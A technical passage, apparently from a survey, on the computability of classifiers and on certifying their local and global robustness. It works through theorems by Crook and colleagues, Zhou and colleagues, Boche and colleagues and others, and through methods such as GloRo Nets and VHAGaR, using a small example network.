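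For a similar reason, no program can decide whether two real numbers are equal. Suppose a program could always decide whether x = 0. Given the stream 0, 0, 0, …, it must answer "yes" after reading finitely many zeros, say 20. But the number 2^−20 also has a stream that begins with 20 zeros, so the program would wrongly answer "yes" for that number too. Avigad and Brattka credit the observation to Émile Borel around 1912 and the proof to Gordon Rice. If two numbers differ, a program can eventually confirm this and determine which is larger.

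Some models of computation avoid the problem by assuming that equality between real numbers is decidable. *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers* (2023) mentions one such model, by Blum, Cucker, Shub and Smale. Its machines compare real numbers exactly in a single step, which no program can do with measurements of limited precision.

### Why a classifier must sometimes give no answer

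A function f of real numbers is computable if a program can turn a stream for x into a stream for f(x). Every computable function is continuous, by the same argument as for equality. For example, no program can compute the function that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others. To output its value at 0 to within 1/4, a program would read only a finite number of zeros from the stream for 0. Some negative number has a stream that begins the same way, so the program would give the same output for it. That output would have to be within 1/4 of both 1 and 0, which is impossible.

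The continuity requirement excludes few functions used in practice. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) lists addition, multiplication, maximum, absolute value, sine and the exponential function as computable, along with every composition of computable functions. A neural network with computable weights therefore has computable scores, whether it uses ReLUs, sigmoids or both.

Turning scores into a class is harder, because classes are discrete. Suppose a program assigned a class to every point on a line, with class A at one end and class B at the other. Somewhere on the line there would be a point with inputs of class A and inputs of another class arbitrarily close to it. The program would have to choose a class for this point after reading finitely many approximations to it. Those approximations also fit every input close enough to the point, so the program would give all those inputs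 the same class, which is a contradiction. A computable classifier that answers for every input in n-dimensional space must therefore give the same class everywhere.

Crook and colleagues avoid this by adding an outcome ⊥, which means that the computation never settles on a class. They define a classifier as a continuous function from inputs to the classes 0, …, k − 1 together with ⊥. Its program writes zeros while it is still computing and then writes the class as a row of ones, so an endless row of zeros means ⊥. (As printed, the code for class 0 contains no ones and therefore looks the same as ⊥, but one extra 1 for every class solves this.)

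A set is open if every point in it has a small ball around it that also lies in the set. Continuity here means that the inputs of each class form an open set. When the program outputs a class, it has read only finitely many approximations of the input, so the same output is correct for every input close enough to share them. The inputs with no answer are those outside all of these open sets, and they form an open set only if there are none or they fill a whole separate part of the input space.

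The example network fits this definition if its program answers A once it has confirmed that the margin is positive, answers B once it has confirmed that the margin is negative, and otherwise keeps computing. A support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, gives no answer on that boundary. A decision tree that tests whether x1 is below 3 gives no answer at x1 = 3, unless both branches lead to the same class and the program explores them at the same time. For neural networks, Crook and colleagues require the winning class's normalised score to exceed a threshold of at least 0.5, which is stricter than picking the class with the highest score and can leave whole regions of inputs with no answer.

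### The four questions

Crook and colleagues define four questions about a classifier f and a region R of inputs:

- **existsValue** returns "true" if some input in R gets class n, and otherwise runs forever.
- **forallValue** returns "true" if every input in R gets class n, and otherwise runs forever.
- **fixedValue** returns 1 if every input in R gets class n, returns 0 if some input in R gets a different class, and otherwise runs forever.
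- **constantValue** returns 1 if all inputs in R get the same class, returns 0 if two different classes occur in R, and otherwise runs forever.

One of their examples is a system that detects attempts to overload a server with traffic. If R contains data that indicate an attack and n is the class "no attack", a "true" from existsValue means the system misses some attacks. If n is the class "attack", a "true" from forallValue means the system catches every attack in R.

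The table gives results for the example network when R is an l-infinity ball around (1, 0), where the robust radius is 0.75. A dash means the computation never ends.

| Question | Radius 0.7 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| existsValue for A | true | true | true |
| existsValue for B | – | – | true |
| forallValue for A | true | – | – |
| fixedValue for A | 1 | – | 0 |
| fixedValue for B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
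| constantValue | 1 | – | 0 |

At radius 0.75, the inputs on part of the ball's bottom edge are ties, so they have no class. The ball contains no input of class B, but not all of its inputs are in class A.

The person running the program doesn't know what a dash in the table indicates. In another example, Crook and colleagues imagine a trading system that should always buy in a certain region, with ⊥ standing for holding the current position. They interpret ⊥ from fixedValue as the system falling short of its target without making a clear mistake. But anyone waiting for the result can't tell whether it is ⊥ or just taking a long time.

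### Compact regions and overt regions

All four questions involve regions with infinitely many inputs, so a program can't check them one at a time. The solution depends on what information the program is given about the region.

A program needs a compact region to answer forallValue. In n-dimensional space, a region is compact if it is bounded and contains its edges, like a square with its sides. Whenever the classifier outputs class A for an input, that answer is also correct on a small open box around the input. If the whole region belongs to class A, these boxes cover it. By a classical theorem, finitely many of them are enough to cover a compact region, so a program that keeps collecting boxes will eventually cover the region and can halt. Pauly (2012), in *On the topological aspects of the theory of represented spaces*, describes compactness as allowing a form of exhaustive search. *Exhaustible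 sets in higher-type computation* (2008) gives algorithms that search some infinite sets completely in finite time.

If a region is not compact, a program may be unable to confirm that a classifier returns A everywhere on it. It could never confirm this for the whole plane, because finitely many bounded boxes cannot cover the plane, and the class might change somewhere outside them.

For existsValue, the region must be overt, meaning that a program can confirm that an open set meets the region whenever it does. A list of points in the region that come arbitrarily close to every point in it is enough. For a square, the points with rational coordinates work. If some input in the square gets class B, so do all inputs close enough to it, and one of those is on the list. To find such a point, the program runs one step of the first test, then two steps of each of the first two tests, and so on,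 until some test returns B. It alternates between tests because the classifier may never answer on some points, and a program that tested them one after another could get stuck.

Classically, every set is overt, so overtness matters only when one asks what a program can do with a particular description of the region. Suppose an engineer wants to check only the inputs in a box that satisfy a physical law g(x) = 0. A program can confirm that an input violates the law by computing g(x) precisely enough to show that it isn't zero, but it can't in general confirm that an input obeys the law exactly. It can still answer forallValue by covering the box with smaller boxes on which either the class is A or the law fails. However, it may be unable to answer existsValue, because it has no way to find inputs that obey the law.

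With an endless stream of sample inputs, the reverse is true. A program can find class B if it occurs among the samples, but can never conclude that class B is absent, because the next sample might be the first of class B. Pauly notes that a program cannot in general compute either kind of information from the other. The region must be overt for testing and compact for proof.

Boxes and balls in n-dimensional space are compact and overt, as are finite sets of inputs. For such regions, a program computes fixedValue by running two searches at once, which can't both succeed. One tries to confirm that every input in the region has the given class, and the other looks for an input of a different class. To compute constantValue, the program runs these searches for every class simultaneously.

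### Testing local robustness

Applying constantValue to a ball gives a test of local robustness, which Crook and colleagues call locallyConstant. It takes an input x, a radius r and a classifier f:

- It returns 1 if every input within distance r of x, including those at exactly r, gets the same class as x.
- It returns 0 if two inputs at distances below r get different classes.
- In all other cases it gives no answer.

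Crook and colleagues prove that locallyConstant is computable if every closed ball in the input space is compact and the space is effectively locally compact, meaning that a program can find a small compact ball around any input. Ordinary n-dimensional space meets both conditions. The proof is in an earlier version of the paper. It uses an algorithm that runs forallValue on the closed ball for each class and, at the same time, existsValue on the closure of the open ball, which consists of the points less than r from the center and their limits.

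For the example network at (1, 0), the lowest margin in the l-infinity ball of radius r is 1.5 − 2r, so the result is 1 if r is below 0.75 and 0 if r is above it. At exactly 0.75 there is no result. No program can avoid this, because it would have to answer after reading r to some finite precision, at which it cannot distinguish 0.75 from slightly smaller radii, where the answer is 1, or slightly larger ones, where it is 0.

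The paper's informal definition includes a second way to get no answer, in which another class appears only on the surface of the ball. This can't happen in ordinary n-dimensional space. If a point on the surface gets class B, then so does every point close enough to it, because the inputs of class B form an open set. Some of those points are inside the ball, so the result is 0. In the example at radius 0.75, the surface contains ties but no input of class B.

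In some input spaces, a closed ball can differ from the closure of the open ball with the same radius. Suppose the inputs are images whose pixel values are whole numbers, and the nearest image of another class differs from the original by exactly four steps in some pixel. At radius 4, that image lies on the ball's surface. The answer is 1 (the class stays constant) just below this radius and 0 (it doesn't) just above it, so a program given only approximations of the radius can't answer at 4. A radius of 4.5 avoids the problem. *Effective local compactness and the hyperspace of located sets* (Pauly, 2019) uses a result by Banakh to show that, for each input, the two sets differ at only countably many radii, which in this example are whole numbers. Every interval of radii therefore contains some that work, and a program can find one.

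Pauly also gives an example where certification fails because balls aren't compact. The space is a hub with infinitely many spikes attached, so every ball around the hub, however small, contains part of infinitely many spikes. A classifier may change its answer on any of them, and a program that has checked finitely many spikes can't rule out a change on the rest, so it can never certify the ball. If only the small balls around an input are compact, locallyConstant still works for radii below a bound that the program can compute.

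The paper's informal definition and its theorem also differ slightly when the input at the centre of the ball has no class. The example network has a tie at (1, −0.75), and every ball around that point contains inputs of both classes. The theorem gives 0 at every radius. The informal definition gives no answer, because it requires an input whose class differs from the centre's. The two versions agree for centres with a class.

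Crook and colleagues suggest using the precision of the measurements as the radius. If a gravitational-wave detector is accurate to within ε and locallyConstant returns 0 at radius ε, an error too small to notice could change the classifier's answer from signal to noise. They also suggest running the test inside a self-driving vehicle to determine whether to rely on the classifier for the current input. Since the test may never halt, the vehicle would need a deadline and would have to stop relying on the classifier for that input if the test hadn't returned an answer by then.

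### Computing the robust radius

Computing the robust radius is harder than running a single test because the radius is a real number, which the program must be able to output to any precision. As the program runs locallyConstant on more and more radii, the largest one certified so far approaches the robust radius from below. These lower bounds alone aren't enough to compute it, because they don't limit the remaining error. Avigad and Brattka recount that Ernst Specker constructed a computable, increasing and bounded sequence of numbers whose limit isn't computable.

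It therefore also needs upper bounds, which it gets from the distances between x and inputs of other classes. Crook and colleagues combine the two in a function called OptimalRadius:

- The largest constant radius is the least upper bound of all radii r for which the closed ball of radius r gets a single class.
- The rival distance is the greatest lower bound of the distances from x to inputs of another class.

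If these two numbers are equal, the lower and upper bounds converge to the same value, and the program can stop once the bounds are within the required precision of each other.

An ordinary binary search for the robust radius can run forever, because a test doesn't halt if the radius it tests equals the robust radius. For the example network at (1, 0), this happens when a search between 0 and 1.5 starts by testing 0.75. The program can avoid getting stuck by testing two radii at the same time, one third and two thirds of the way along the interval. At most one of them can equal the robust radius, so at least one test halts, and its result removes at least a third of the interval. In the example, the first two radii are 0.5 and 1, and testing them narrows the search to the interval between them.

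However, the paper's conditions for OptimalRadius don't guarantee that the two numbers are equal. They require that x has a class, that some other input has a different class, and that every thin shell around x contains an input with some class. The last condition rules out a ring of unclassified inputs surrounding x, but not a patch of them on one side.

Suppose x is the origin and a classifier gives class A to inputs left of the line x1 = 5 and class B to inputs right of it, except on a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0), where it gives no answer. Every shell around the origin still contains classified inputs, for example on its left side. The classifier is no longer constant on a ball around the origin once the radius reaches 1, because the ball then touches the disc, but the nearest class B inputs are 5 away. For every radius from 1 to 5, locallyConstant runs forever.

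A small ReLU network can fail in the same way without any deliberate refusal. Consider a network with one input x and the margin

m = max(0, x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x) − 2·max(0, x − 2).

The margin is 1 at x = 0, touches zero at x = 1, becomes positive again, and turns negative only for x above 3. All the stated conditions hold. At x = 0, the largest constant radius is 1, because x = 1 is a tie, but the rival distance is 3.

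Requiring the two numbers to be equal repairs the proof. They are equal if, for example, every unclassified input has inputs of at least two classes arbitrarily close to it. The example network with two inputs satisfies this condition, since every tie has inputs of class A just above it and inputs of class B just below. The network's robust radius is therefore computable at every input that isn't a tie.

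When the two numbers differ, a program can't compute the largest constant radius, because it can't approach that number from above. To do so, it would have to confirm that the inputs in the disc never receive a class, and it can't distinguish an input without a class from one whose class takes a long time to compute.

### From the theorem to a verifier

The search for a covering by boxes closely resembles interval bound propagation. Avigad and Brattka describe a theorem by Andrzej Grzegorczyk from the 1950s about functions on the interval from 0 to 1. Such a function f is computable exactly when a program can assign an output interval to every input interval with rational endpoints, so that an input interval inside another gets an output interval inside the other's, and the output intervals shrink to f(x) as the input intervals shrink to x. Interval propagation through a network does this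 for boxes.

A verifier can therefore implement the theorem on locallyConstant by running two processes in parallel. One splits the ball into ever smaller boxes and returns 1 once the interval bounds on the margin are positive on every box. The other tests points with rational coordinates inside the ball and returns 0 if the classifier assigns one of them a different class.

In the example network, interval bounds on a square with sides of length w along the bottom edge of the ball can be as low as 1.5 − 2r − w. The squares must therefore have sides shorter than the lowest margin, 1.5 − 2r. If the program repeatedly halves the sides of all squares, it needs the following numbers:

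| Radius | Lowest margin | Equal squares needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 256 |
| 0.74 | 0.02 | 16,384 |
| 0.749 | 0.002 | 1,048,576 |
| 0.75 | 0 | no number is enough |

Splitting only the squares whose lower bound isn't yet positive takes much less computation. At radius 0.7, it needs 37 squares instead of 256, because large squares are enough in the upper half of the ball.

At radius 0.8, the ball contains class B, so the search over points produces the answer. In this example, the search tests the inner points of a grid and halves the spacing each time. At a spacing of 0.05, the lowest row of points lies at x2 = −0.75, where many inputs are exact ties. If the program knows the network's weights only through approximations, its computations at those ties never end, so it must move on to the next grid while they are still running. At a spacing of 0.025, the lowest row lies at x2 = −0.775,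 where the margin is −0.05 for most of the points, and the program returns 0.

Of the branch-and-bound verifiers described earlier, those that split inputs and also search for counterexamples follow the same plan with better bounds. Crook and colleagues find it disappointing that methods built around ReLU networks need a different theoretical framework when a sigmoid replaces the ReLU. In the two processes above, that replacement changes only the interval bound for each neuron. However, these processes can't settle ties, whereas splitting on the neurons of a ReLU network can.

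The program can also compute the lowest margin itself. As *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* explains, a computable function on a compact region has a computable modulus of continuity, a rule for how close two inputs must be for their outputs to differ by less than a chosen amount. The program uses this rule to choose a fine enough grid, evaluates the margin at every grid point and takes the lowest value. This gives the lowest margin to any required precision, but the program still cannot decide whether it is exactly zero.

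The input where the margin is lowest, however, may not be computable. Avigad and Brattka report that Specker constructed a computable function on the interval from 0 to 1 that reaches its maximum at a number no program can compute. Reversing the function's sign gives a margin that is lowest at that number. A verifier can still find counterexamples, because any input with a negative margin is one, and some of these inputs have fractions as coordinates.

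### Running time and the need for the assumptions

Crook and colleagues make no claims about running time, and they state that their procedures aren't meant for implementation. The squares in the example show why, since the work grows without limit as the radius approaches 0.75, and so no running-time bound can hold for all radii. The number of coordinates also matters, because each additional coordinate doubles the number of boxes produced by halving every side of a box.

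Computable analysis has a theory of running time, which the earlier version of the paper mentions. Running time generally depends on both the whole stream of approximations and the required precision. Matthias Schröder characterised the spaces in which it can depend on the precision alone, and among separable metric spaces these are exactly the locally compact ones. The assumption that makes locallyConstant computable would therefore also be convenient for a theory of its running time, but Crook and colleagues don't develop one.

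The underlying operations on sets can nevertheless run as code. *Formalizing Hyperspaces and Operations on Subsets of Polish Spaces* (2024) develops open, closed, compact and overt sets in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The paper also extracts working programs from the proofs and uses them to draw fractals, but not the stable regions of classifiers.

In their conclusion, Crook and colleagues call their assumptions necessary, but they leave the counterexamples needed to show this to future work. For the assumptions about regions, a result they quote from Pauly provides much of the argument. If a way of describing regions lets a program confirm that an open property holds throughout a region, the program can also convert that description into the information that makes the region compact. The same is true of overt regions and the search for a point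 with the property. Therefore, forallValue requires a compact region and existsValue requires an overt one.

A program also can't always report ⊥ as a definite result. Given any program P, we can define a classifier that runs P on every input and returns class A if P halts, but never answers if P doesn't halt. This classifier fits the definition in both cases, since the inputs of class A are either all inputs or none. A version of constantValue that reported "some inputs have no class" would then determine whether P halts, which Turing proved no algorithm can do for every program.

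## Decision boundaries and classifiers that may decline to answer

Ordinary classification software returns a class for every input. If two classes tie for the highest score, it applies a fixed rule, such as picking the first class on the list. A program that works from approximations can't confirm a tie, so it can't apply such a rule. If it answers everywhere in n-dimensional space, it must give every input the same class.

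### Why a classifier that always answers is constant

A halving search finds a point where such a program would fail. We start with a segment that has class A at one end and a different class at the other. We repeatedly halve it, keeping a half whose first end gets A and whose other end doesn't. The halves shrink to a single point z. The approximations that the program reads before it classifies z also fit both ends of a short enough half, so both ends would get the same class, contradicting how we chose the halves. In the example network, a search between (1, 0) and (1, −1) converges to the tie at (1, −0.75).

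Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, derive the same result from continuity. If a continuous classifier used two or more classes, the inputs in each class would form an open set, and these sets would split the input space into separate pieces. A connected space, such as a line or a cube, cannot be split this way.

The halving proof also works when inputs are restricted to computable numbers, as in Boche and colleagues' work, where continuity alone is not enough. The computable numbers have gaps at the non-computable numbers, so a classifier can switch class at a gap and still be continuous. No program can compute such a classifier. If one could, the halving search would also be a program, so the point z would be a computable number and the same contradiction would follow.

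### Returning every class that occurs nearby

Zhou and colleagues avoid the obstacle by returning a set of classes instead of one. They start from the reachability map, which takes a closed set of inputs and returns all the classes that occur in it. This map can change abruptly, because a set may contain only inputs of class A while every slightly larger set also contains inputs of class B. They call a map robust if a small enough enlargement of the input set never adds a class to the result.

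Every classifier on a bounded, closed box provably has a tightest robust approximation. This is the robust map that, given a set of inputs, returns as few classes as possible without leaving out any that occur in the set. For a single input x, it returns the classes that occur within distance δ of x for every δ > 0.

One example is a classifier on the numbers from −1 to 1 that assigns class c1 to all numbers up to and including 0, and c2 to the rest. The tightest robust approximation returns {c1} below 0 and {c2} above 0. At 0 it returns {c1, c2}, because inputs of class c2 lie arbitrarily close to 0.

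Every robust approximation of a classifier with two or more classes returns several classes for some inputs. If a robust approximation returned a single class for every input, it would have to match the original classifier, which would then be continuous and therefore constant. The tightest approximation returns several classes only on the boundaries between classes, which usually have zero volume.

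The same thing happens with whole regions. If ties in the example network count as class A, the l-infinity ball of radius 0.75 around (1, 0) contains only class A, but the tightest robust approximation returns {A, B} because any enlargement of the ball includes points of class B. For smaller balls around (1, 0), it returns {A}. A set of classes can be more useful than no answer. For example, a system that can't tell a 50 km/h sign from a 60 km/h sign may still be able to rule out a stop sign.

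Zhou and colleagues describe the computability of the tightest approximation as an open problem in general, but some cases are easy to settle. For a ReLU network with exactly known weights, a program can run an exact verifier on smaller and smaller boxes around the input and remove each class that no longer occurs. It eventually removes every class that doesn't belong, though there may be no way to tell when it has finished.

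For arbitrary computable scores, there may be no such program. Consider a margin that just touches zero at infinitely many points, one for each program. If the nth program halts, we lower the margin slightly at the nth point, with a smaller change the longer the program ran. The margin is still computable, because a program that hasn't halted after many steps can change it only a little. If ties count as class A, the tightest approximation at the nth point is {A} exactly when the nth program runs forever, and no algorithm can confirm this for every program that runs forever. It is harder to tell whether such a program exists for networks with sigmoids, because ruling out a class can require proving that a margin touches zero without falling below it. This is the difficulty behind Tarski's exponential function problem.

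*Robustness Analysis via Horofunction Compactification* (2026) later extended the approximations to non-compact input spaces by embedding them in compact ones. If the embedding is Lipschitz continuous, a suitable approximation on the larger space yields a robust approximation on the original. This approximation isn't guaranteed to be the tightest or to be computable. In practice, Zhou and colleagues expect to use looser approximations, which return several classes on a strip around the boundary.

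### Gaps between classes and rounded inputs

Restricting the inputs also avoids the obstacle. Boche and colleagues prove that a classifier on a set D of inputs is computable exactly when each class is semi-decidable in D, meaning that a program can confirm membership for every input in that class. In their example, D contains the numbers between 0 and 1, which form class 1, and the numbers between 2 and 3, which form class 2. A program only needs to check whether the input is above or below 1.5, and a rough approximation of the input is enough because no input lies near 1.5.

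They also state that a classifier can't be computable if two of its classes come arbitrarily close together. This is true if the inputs include a point where the classes meet, as they do on an unbroken interval, but not in general. Suppose D contains every number between 0 and 2 except 1, and the class changes at 1. A program can compute the class by waiting until the approximations show which side of 1 the input is on, even though the distance between the classes is zero.

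Many applications can't rely on gaps between classes, because the classifier should also recognise inputs that belong to none of them. If all numbers outside the two intervals in the example get a third class, "none of these", the inputs fill the whole line and no program can compute the classifier. The outcome ⊥ in computable analysis avoids this problem because the program never has to confirm that the outcome is ⊥.

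One could also accept an imperfect classifier and add a second program, which Boche and colleagues call an exit flag, to warn when the classifier's output is wrong. On a connected set of inputs, an exit flag that always answers faces the same obstacle, since it is itself a classifier with the two classes "right" and "wrong". A flag that only confirms good outputs, and may otherwise run forever, is sometimes possible. Their example approximates the sign function, which jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, by (2/π)·arctan(x). The error is below 0.1 wherever |x| exceeds about 6.3, and a program can confirm this for each such x. Replacing x by 1000x shrinks the unconfirmed interval to |x| ≤ 0.0063, but no computable function eliminates it.

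Boche and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee that a self-driving car will signal that it needs help whenever computability limits its performance. Crook and colleagues reached a more favourable result because they started from a classifier that a program can evaluate. Their tests compare the classifier's answers with each other, whereas an exit flag requires comparing them with the right answers, which may be impossible for any program to compute.

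Even if a network computes the right answers, a training algorithm may be unable to find it. Boche and colleagues consider networks of a fixed shape, with at least three neurons in the first hidden layer and an activation function that is Lipschitz continuous but not a straight line. They prove that for every training algorithm and every number n, there is such a network that the algorithm can't recover exactly from any n examples of its inputs and outputs. This is because two of these networks can compute almost identical functions even though every set of weights for one function is far from every set for the other. A computable training algorithm is continuous, so it can't jump between distant weights when the data barely change. If a small error on the training data is acceptable, an algorithm can succeed by trying networks with rational weights one by one until one fits, but this would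 take far too long in practice.

Rounding removes most of these limits. If there are finitely many possible inputs, every classifier is computable, because a program can look up each class in a table. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels the table would need about 10^7398 entries, so the result holds only in principle. Boche and colleagues also prove that an algorithm can recover the function of any network of a given shape with whole-number weights from suitably chosen training examples. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* shows that for any ideal robust classifier on floating-point inputs, some network gives exactly the same answers and can be proved robust with interval bounds. The corresponding theorem for real inputs guarantees only a close approximation.

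If the original problem concerns real quantities, however, rounding them brings the difficulty back. Suppose the correct class changes at 0.3 and a program rounds every input to the nearest whole number. Inputs between 0.3 and 0.5 then get the wrong class, and no program can decide for every real input whether it lies in that range.

### The objection that robustness cannot be certified

Decision boundaries also underlie a broader objection to certificates. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, call a classifier globally robust if any two inputs within distance ε of each other get the same class. On a real-valued input space, only a constant classifier meets this definition. If two inputs have different classes, the straight line between them can be divided into steps no longer than ε. At least one of those steps must change the class, which violates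 the definition.

Rounding doesn't help here if ε is at least one rounding step. Izza and Marques-Silva tested binarized neural networks, which compute with numbers that take only two values. In every experiment, a logic solver found inputs whose class changed when a single feature changed.

For real-valued inputs, they also conclude that at least one input has no stable ball of any size. They illustrate this with a classifier trained on five numbers, of which 0, 0.3 and 0.4 are in class 0, and 0.7 and 1 are in class 1. The trained classifier switches class at about 0.6946. At 0.7 it is locally robust for radii below 0.0054, but at the switching point it isn't robust for any radius.

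Evaluating robustness on a fixed test set has a weakness. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, warn that a classifier may be robust on 70% of one test set but only 40% of another that differs very slightly, because more of the second set's inputs happen to lie near a decision boundary.

Izza and Marques-Silva's argument doesn't support their conclusion that robustness can't be certified at all and that competition results declaring networks robust are "necessarily incorrect". A verifier proves a statement about one region. For their classifier, the statement "every number from 0.695 to 0.705 gets class 1" is true, whatever happens at 0.6946. It becomes misleading only if someone takes it as a claim about the whole classifier. The definition they criticise, which they quote from earlier work, does encourage this reading because it requires a guarantee around "any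 input". A better definition would let the guaranteed radius be zero at some inputs.

Their own proposal also relies on local proofs. They recommend using robustness tools to explain a classifier's answer by a small set of features that, when fixed, guarantee the class within distance ε. If no feature needs to be fixed, as in one of their examples, this guarantee is exactly local robustness.

Local certificates also cover inputs that nobody has tested. If the ball of radius r around x is stable, then every input at a smaller distance d from x has a stable ball of radius r − d around it. In the one-number classifier, a certificate of radius 0.3 at 1 implies one of radius 0.2 at 0.9. Calzavara and colleagues propose a stricter measure, resilience, which requires a correct answer at the test input and stability at every input in a neighbourhood of it. If the neighbourhood and the attack are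 balls in the same norm, a verifier can check the stability by checking a single ball around the test input, with a radius equal to the sum of the two radii.

A set of certificates can't be used to tell how often future inputs will fall near a boundary, and the volume of input space near the boundary is a poor guide. For example, a classifier might sort 32 by 32 colour images into bright and dark by whether their average pixel value exceeds one half. About 99.7% of images made of uniform random noise lie within an l-infinity distance of 4/255 of its boundary, because their averages are very close to one half. Photographs vary much more in brightness, so most lie further away.

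### Refusing to answer near a boundary

A classifier that can refuse to answer can be globally robust. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add a class ⊥ that means "not certified". They call a classifier globally robust at distance ε if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class or at least one of them gets ⊥. A path through the input space can still lead from one class to another, but it has to cross a region where the classifier outputs ⊥.

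Their networks, called GloRo Nets, compute a score for ⊥ from Lipschitz constants. Let y_i be the score of class i, K_i a Lipschitz constant for that score, and j the class with the highest score. The score for ⊥ is

y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε over all classes i other than j.

This is the highest value a rival could reach if, over a distance ε, its score rose and the winner's fell as fast as possible. The network answers j only if y_j exceeds y_⊥, so every answer proves that the ball of radius ε around the input is stable. Using ε/2 in the formula is enough to make the network globally robust at distance ε, because if two answered inputs lie within ε of each other, their midpoint lies in both stable balls of radius ε/2, so all three points have the same class.

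In the example network, each score has an l-infinity Lipschitz constant of 2, so under this rule the network answers where the margin exceeds 4ε. At (1, 0), the margin is 1.5, so the network answers only if ε is below 0.375. Leino and colleagues also describe a tighter version that uses the Lipschitz constant of the score difference. That constant is also 2 in this network, so the tighter version answers at (1, 0) for every ε below the robust radius of 0.75.

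For large networks, GloRo Nets bound the Lipschitz constants by multiplying the norms of the layers, which normally gives bounds too loose to be useful. Training solves this problem because ⊥, the output for declining to answer, is never the correct label. Training therefore penalises refusals and favours weights that keep the bound small. On CIFAR-10, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant was more than ten million for an ordinarily trained network and 15.8 for a GloRo Net.

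The table gives results for l2 balls. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and certifies.

| Images | Radius | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy of a GloRo Net, ignoring refusals | Certified accuracy of the GloRo Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 62.8% |
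| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 36/255 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 22.4% |

The CIFAR-10 network withholds a correct answer for 18.6% of the test images. An attack changed the class for 7.8% of the images, which justified refusing those. For the other 10.8%, either the Lipschitz bound was too loose or the attack was too weak. The radius is also so small that a change of this size, spread evenly over an image, alters each pixel value by less than 1/255 of its range.

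The best earlier method with deterministic guarantees reached 51.3% on CIFAR-10. Randomised smoothing reached 64.2%, but its certificates have a small chance of being wrong. It also took more than ten hours to certify the test set, while the GloRo Net took 0.4 seconds.

*On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2023) attributes the usual loss of accuracy in robust training to the continuity of the score functions, and suggests training separate functions for separate regions. A theorem by Leino and colleagues limits how much continuity can explain. If local Lipschitz constants can certify a finite set of points, then some continuous function classifies those points the same way and can be certified with a single global constant. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function, or that the function will be accurate on new inputs.

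Calzavara and colleagues point out that any existing classifier can be made globally robust without retraining: compute a set of inputs at which it is provably stable, and return ⊥ everywhere else. For decision trees and tree ensembles, the exact set may consist of exponentially many pieces, so they developed a way to compute a smaller set more easily. Izza and Marques-Silva also mention classifiers that can refuse, but describe them as a shift from checking robustness afterwards to training for it.

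A classifier that refuses every input is globally robust but useless, so a claim of global robustness means little without the share of inputs the classifier answers. An attacker can still push an answered input into the region where the classifier refuses, which matters if someone needs an answer quickly.

On real-valued inputs, an explicit refusal also brings back the continuity obstacle, at the boundary between answered and refused inputs. A program can avoid this by using two overlapping tests instead of one exact threshold. For the example network with ε = 0.25, it can answer once the approximations show that the margin is above 1, or refuse once they show that it is below 1.1. At least one of these conditions is true for every input, so the program always halts. For margins between 1 and 1.1, the outcome may depend on which approximations the program receives, but every input it answers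 still has a stable ball of radius 0.25.

### Restricting the claim to confident inputs

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, weaken the stability requirement without changing the classifier. They measure confidence by the margin and require stability only for inputs whose margin is at least a threshold δ. They look for the lowest δ for which every such input keeps its class under a given perturbation.

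For class A in the example network and l-infinity changes of up to r, that threshold is 2r, apart from ties. The margin can fall by at most 2r, so any input with a higher margin is stable. At (5, r − 0.75) the margin is exactly 2r, and lowering x2 by r produces a tie. With r = 0.5, every class A input with a margin above 1 is stable, and the network's scores are enough to check this for a new input. The threshold can also exclude robust inputs. With r = 0.9 the threshold is 1.8, which excludes the point (−0.5, 0) because its margin is 1.5, even though its robust radius is 1.

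GloRo Nets use a similar rule, answering only if the margin is large enough. They derive the required margin from a Lipschitz bound, whereas Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen search for the smallest sufficient margin.

Their verifier, VHAGaR, looks for the input with the highest margin that an allowed perturbation can still move out of its class. It encodes this search as a mixed-integer program with two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the perturbed input. The second copy doubles the number of binary variables, and the worst-case running time is exponential in that number. VHAGaR saves time by recording how the copies are related. If the perturbation blackens one pixel, for example, every neuron that doesn't depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies. VHAGaR also runs an attack that adjusts many inputs at once, searching for confidently classified inputs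 that a perturbation can still move out of their class. Each one it finds gives a lower bound on this margin, while the solver works on an upper bound. A user can stop at any time and use the upper bound as a safe threshold.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested VHAGaR on small networks that classify digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, with a time limit of three hours. The average gap between the two bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, and VHAGaR was about 130 times faster. In one test, they looked for the highest confidence a network could have in the digit 2 and still switch its answer to 3 when a square of 3 by 3 pixels at the centre of the image was blackened. VHAGaR found the exact threshold. Estimates from sampled images were a third of the true value, so anyone relying on them would have trusted classifications that the black square could still change.

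The property covers all possible inputs, including meaningless noise, so an image that no camera would produce can raise the threshold. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that nobody has a formal description of meaningful images that would let a verifier exclude the rest. The property can also be vacuously true, because a strong enough perturbation raises the threshold above every margin the network can produce, and the guarantee then applies to no input.

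### Robustness as truth throughout a neighbourhood

Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, define robustness in a formal logic, without a radius or a threshold. A statement such as "this is a 5" is robust at an input if it is true throughout some open set that contains the input. An input on the boundary of a class may be a 5 without robustly being a 5. Under this definition, the boundary inputs that Izza and Marques-Silva use to argue against certification are ordinary cases where the robust statement is false, and they don't affect whether it is true elsewhere.

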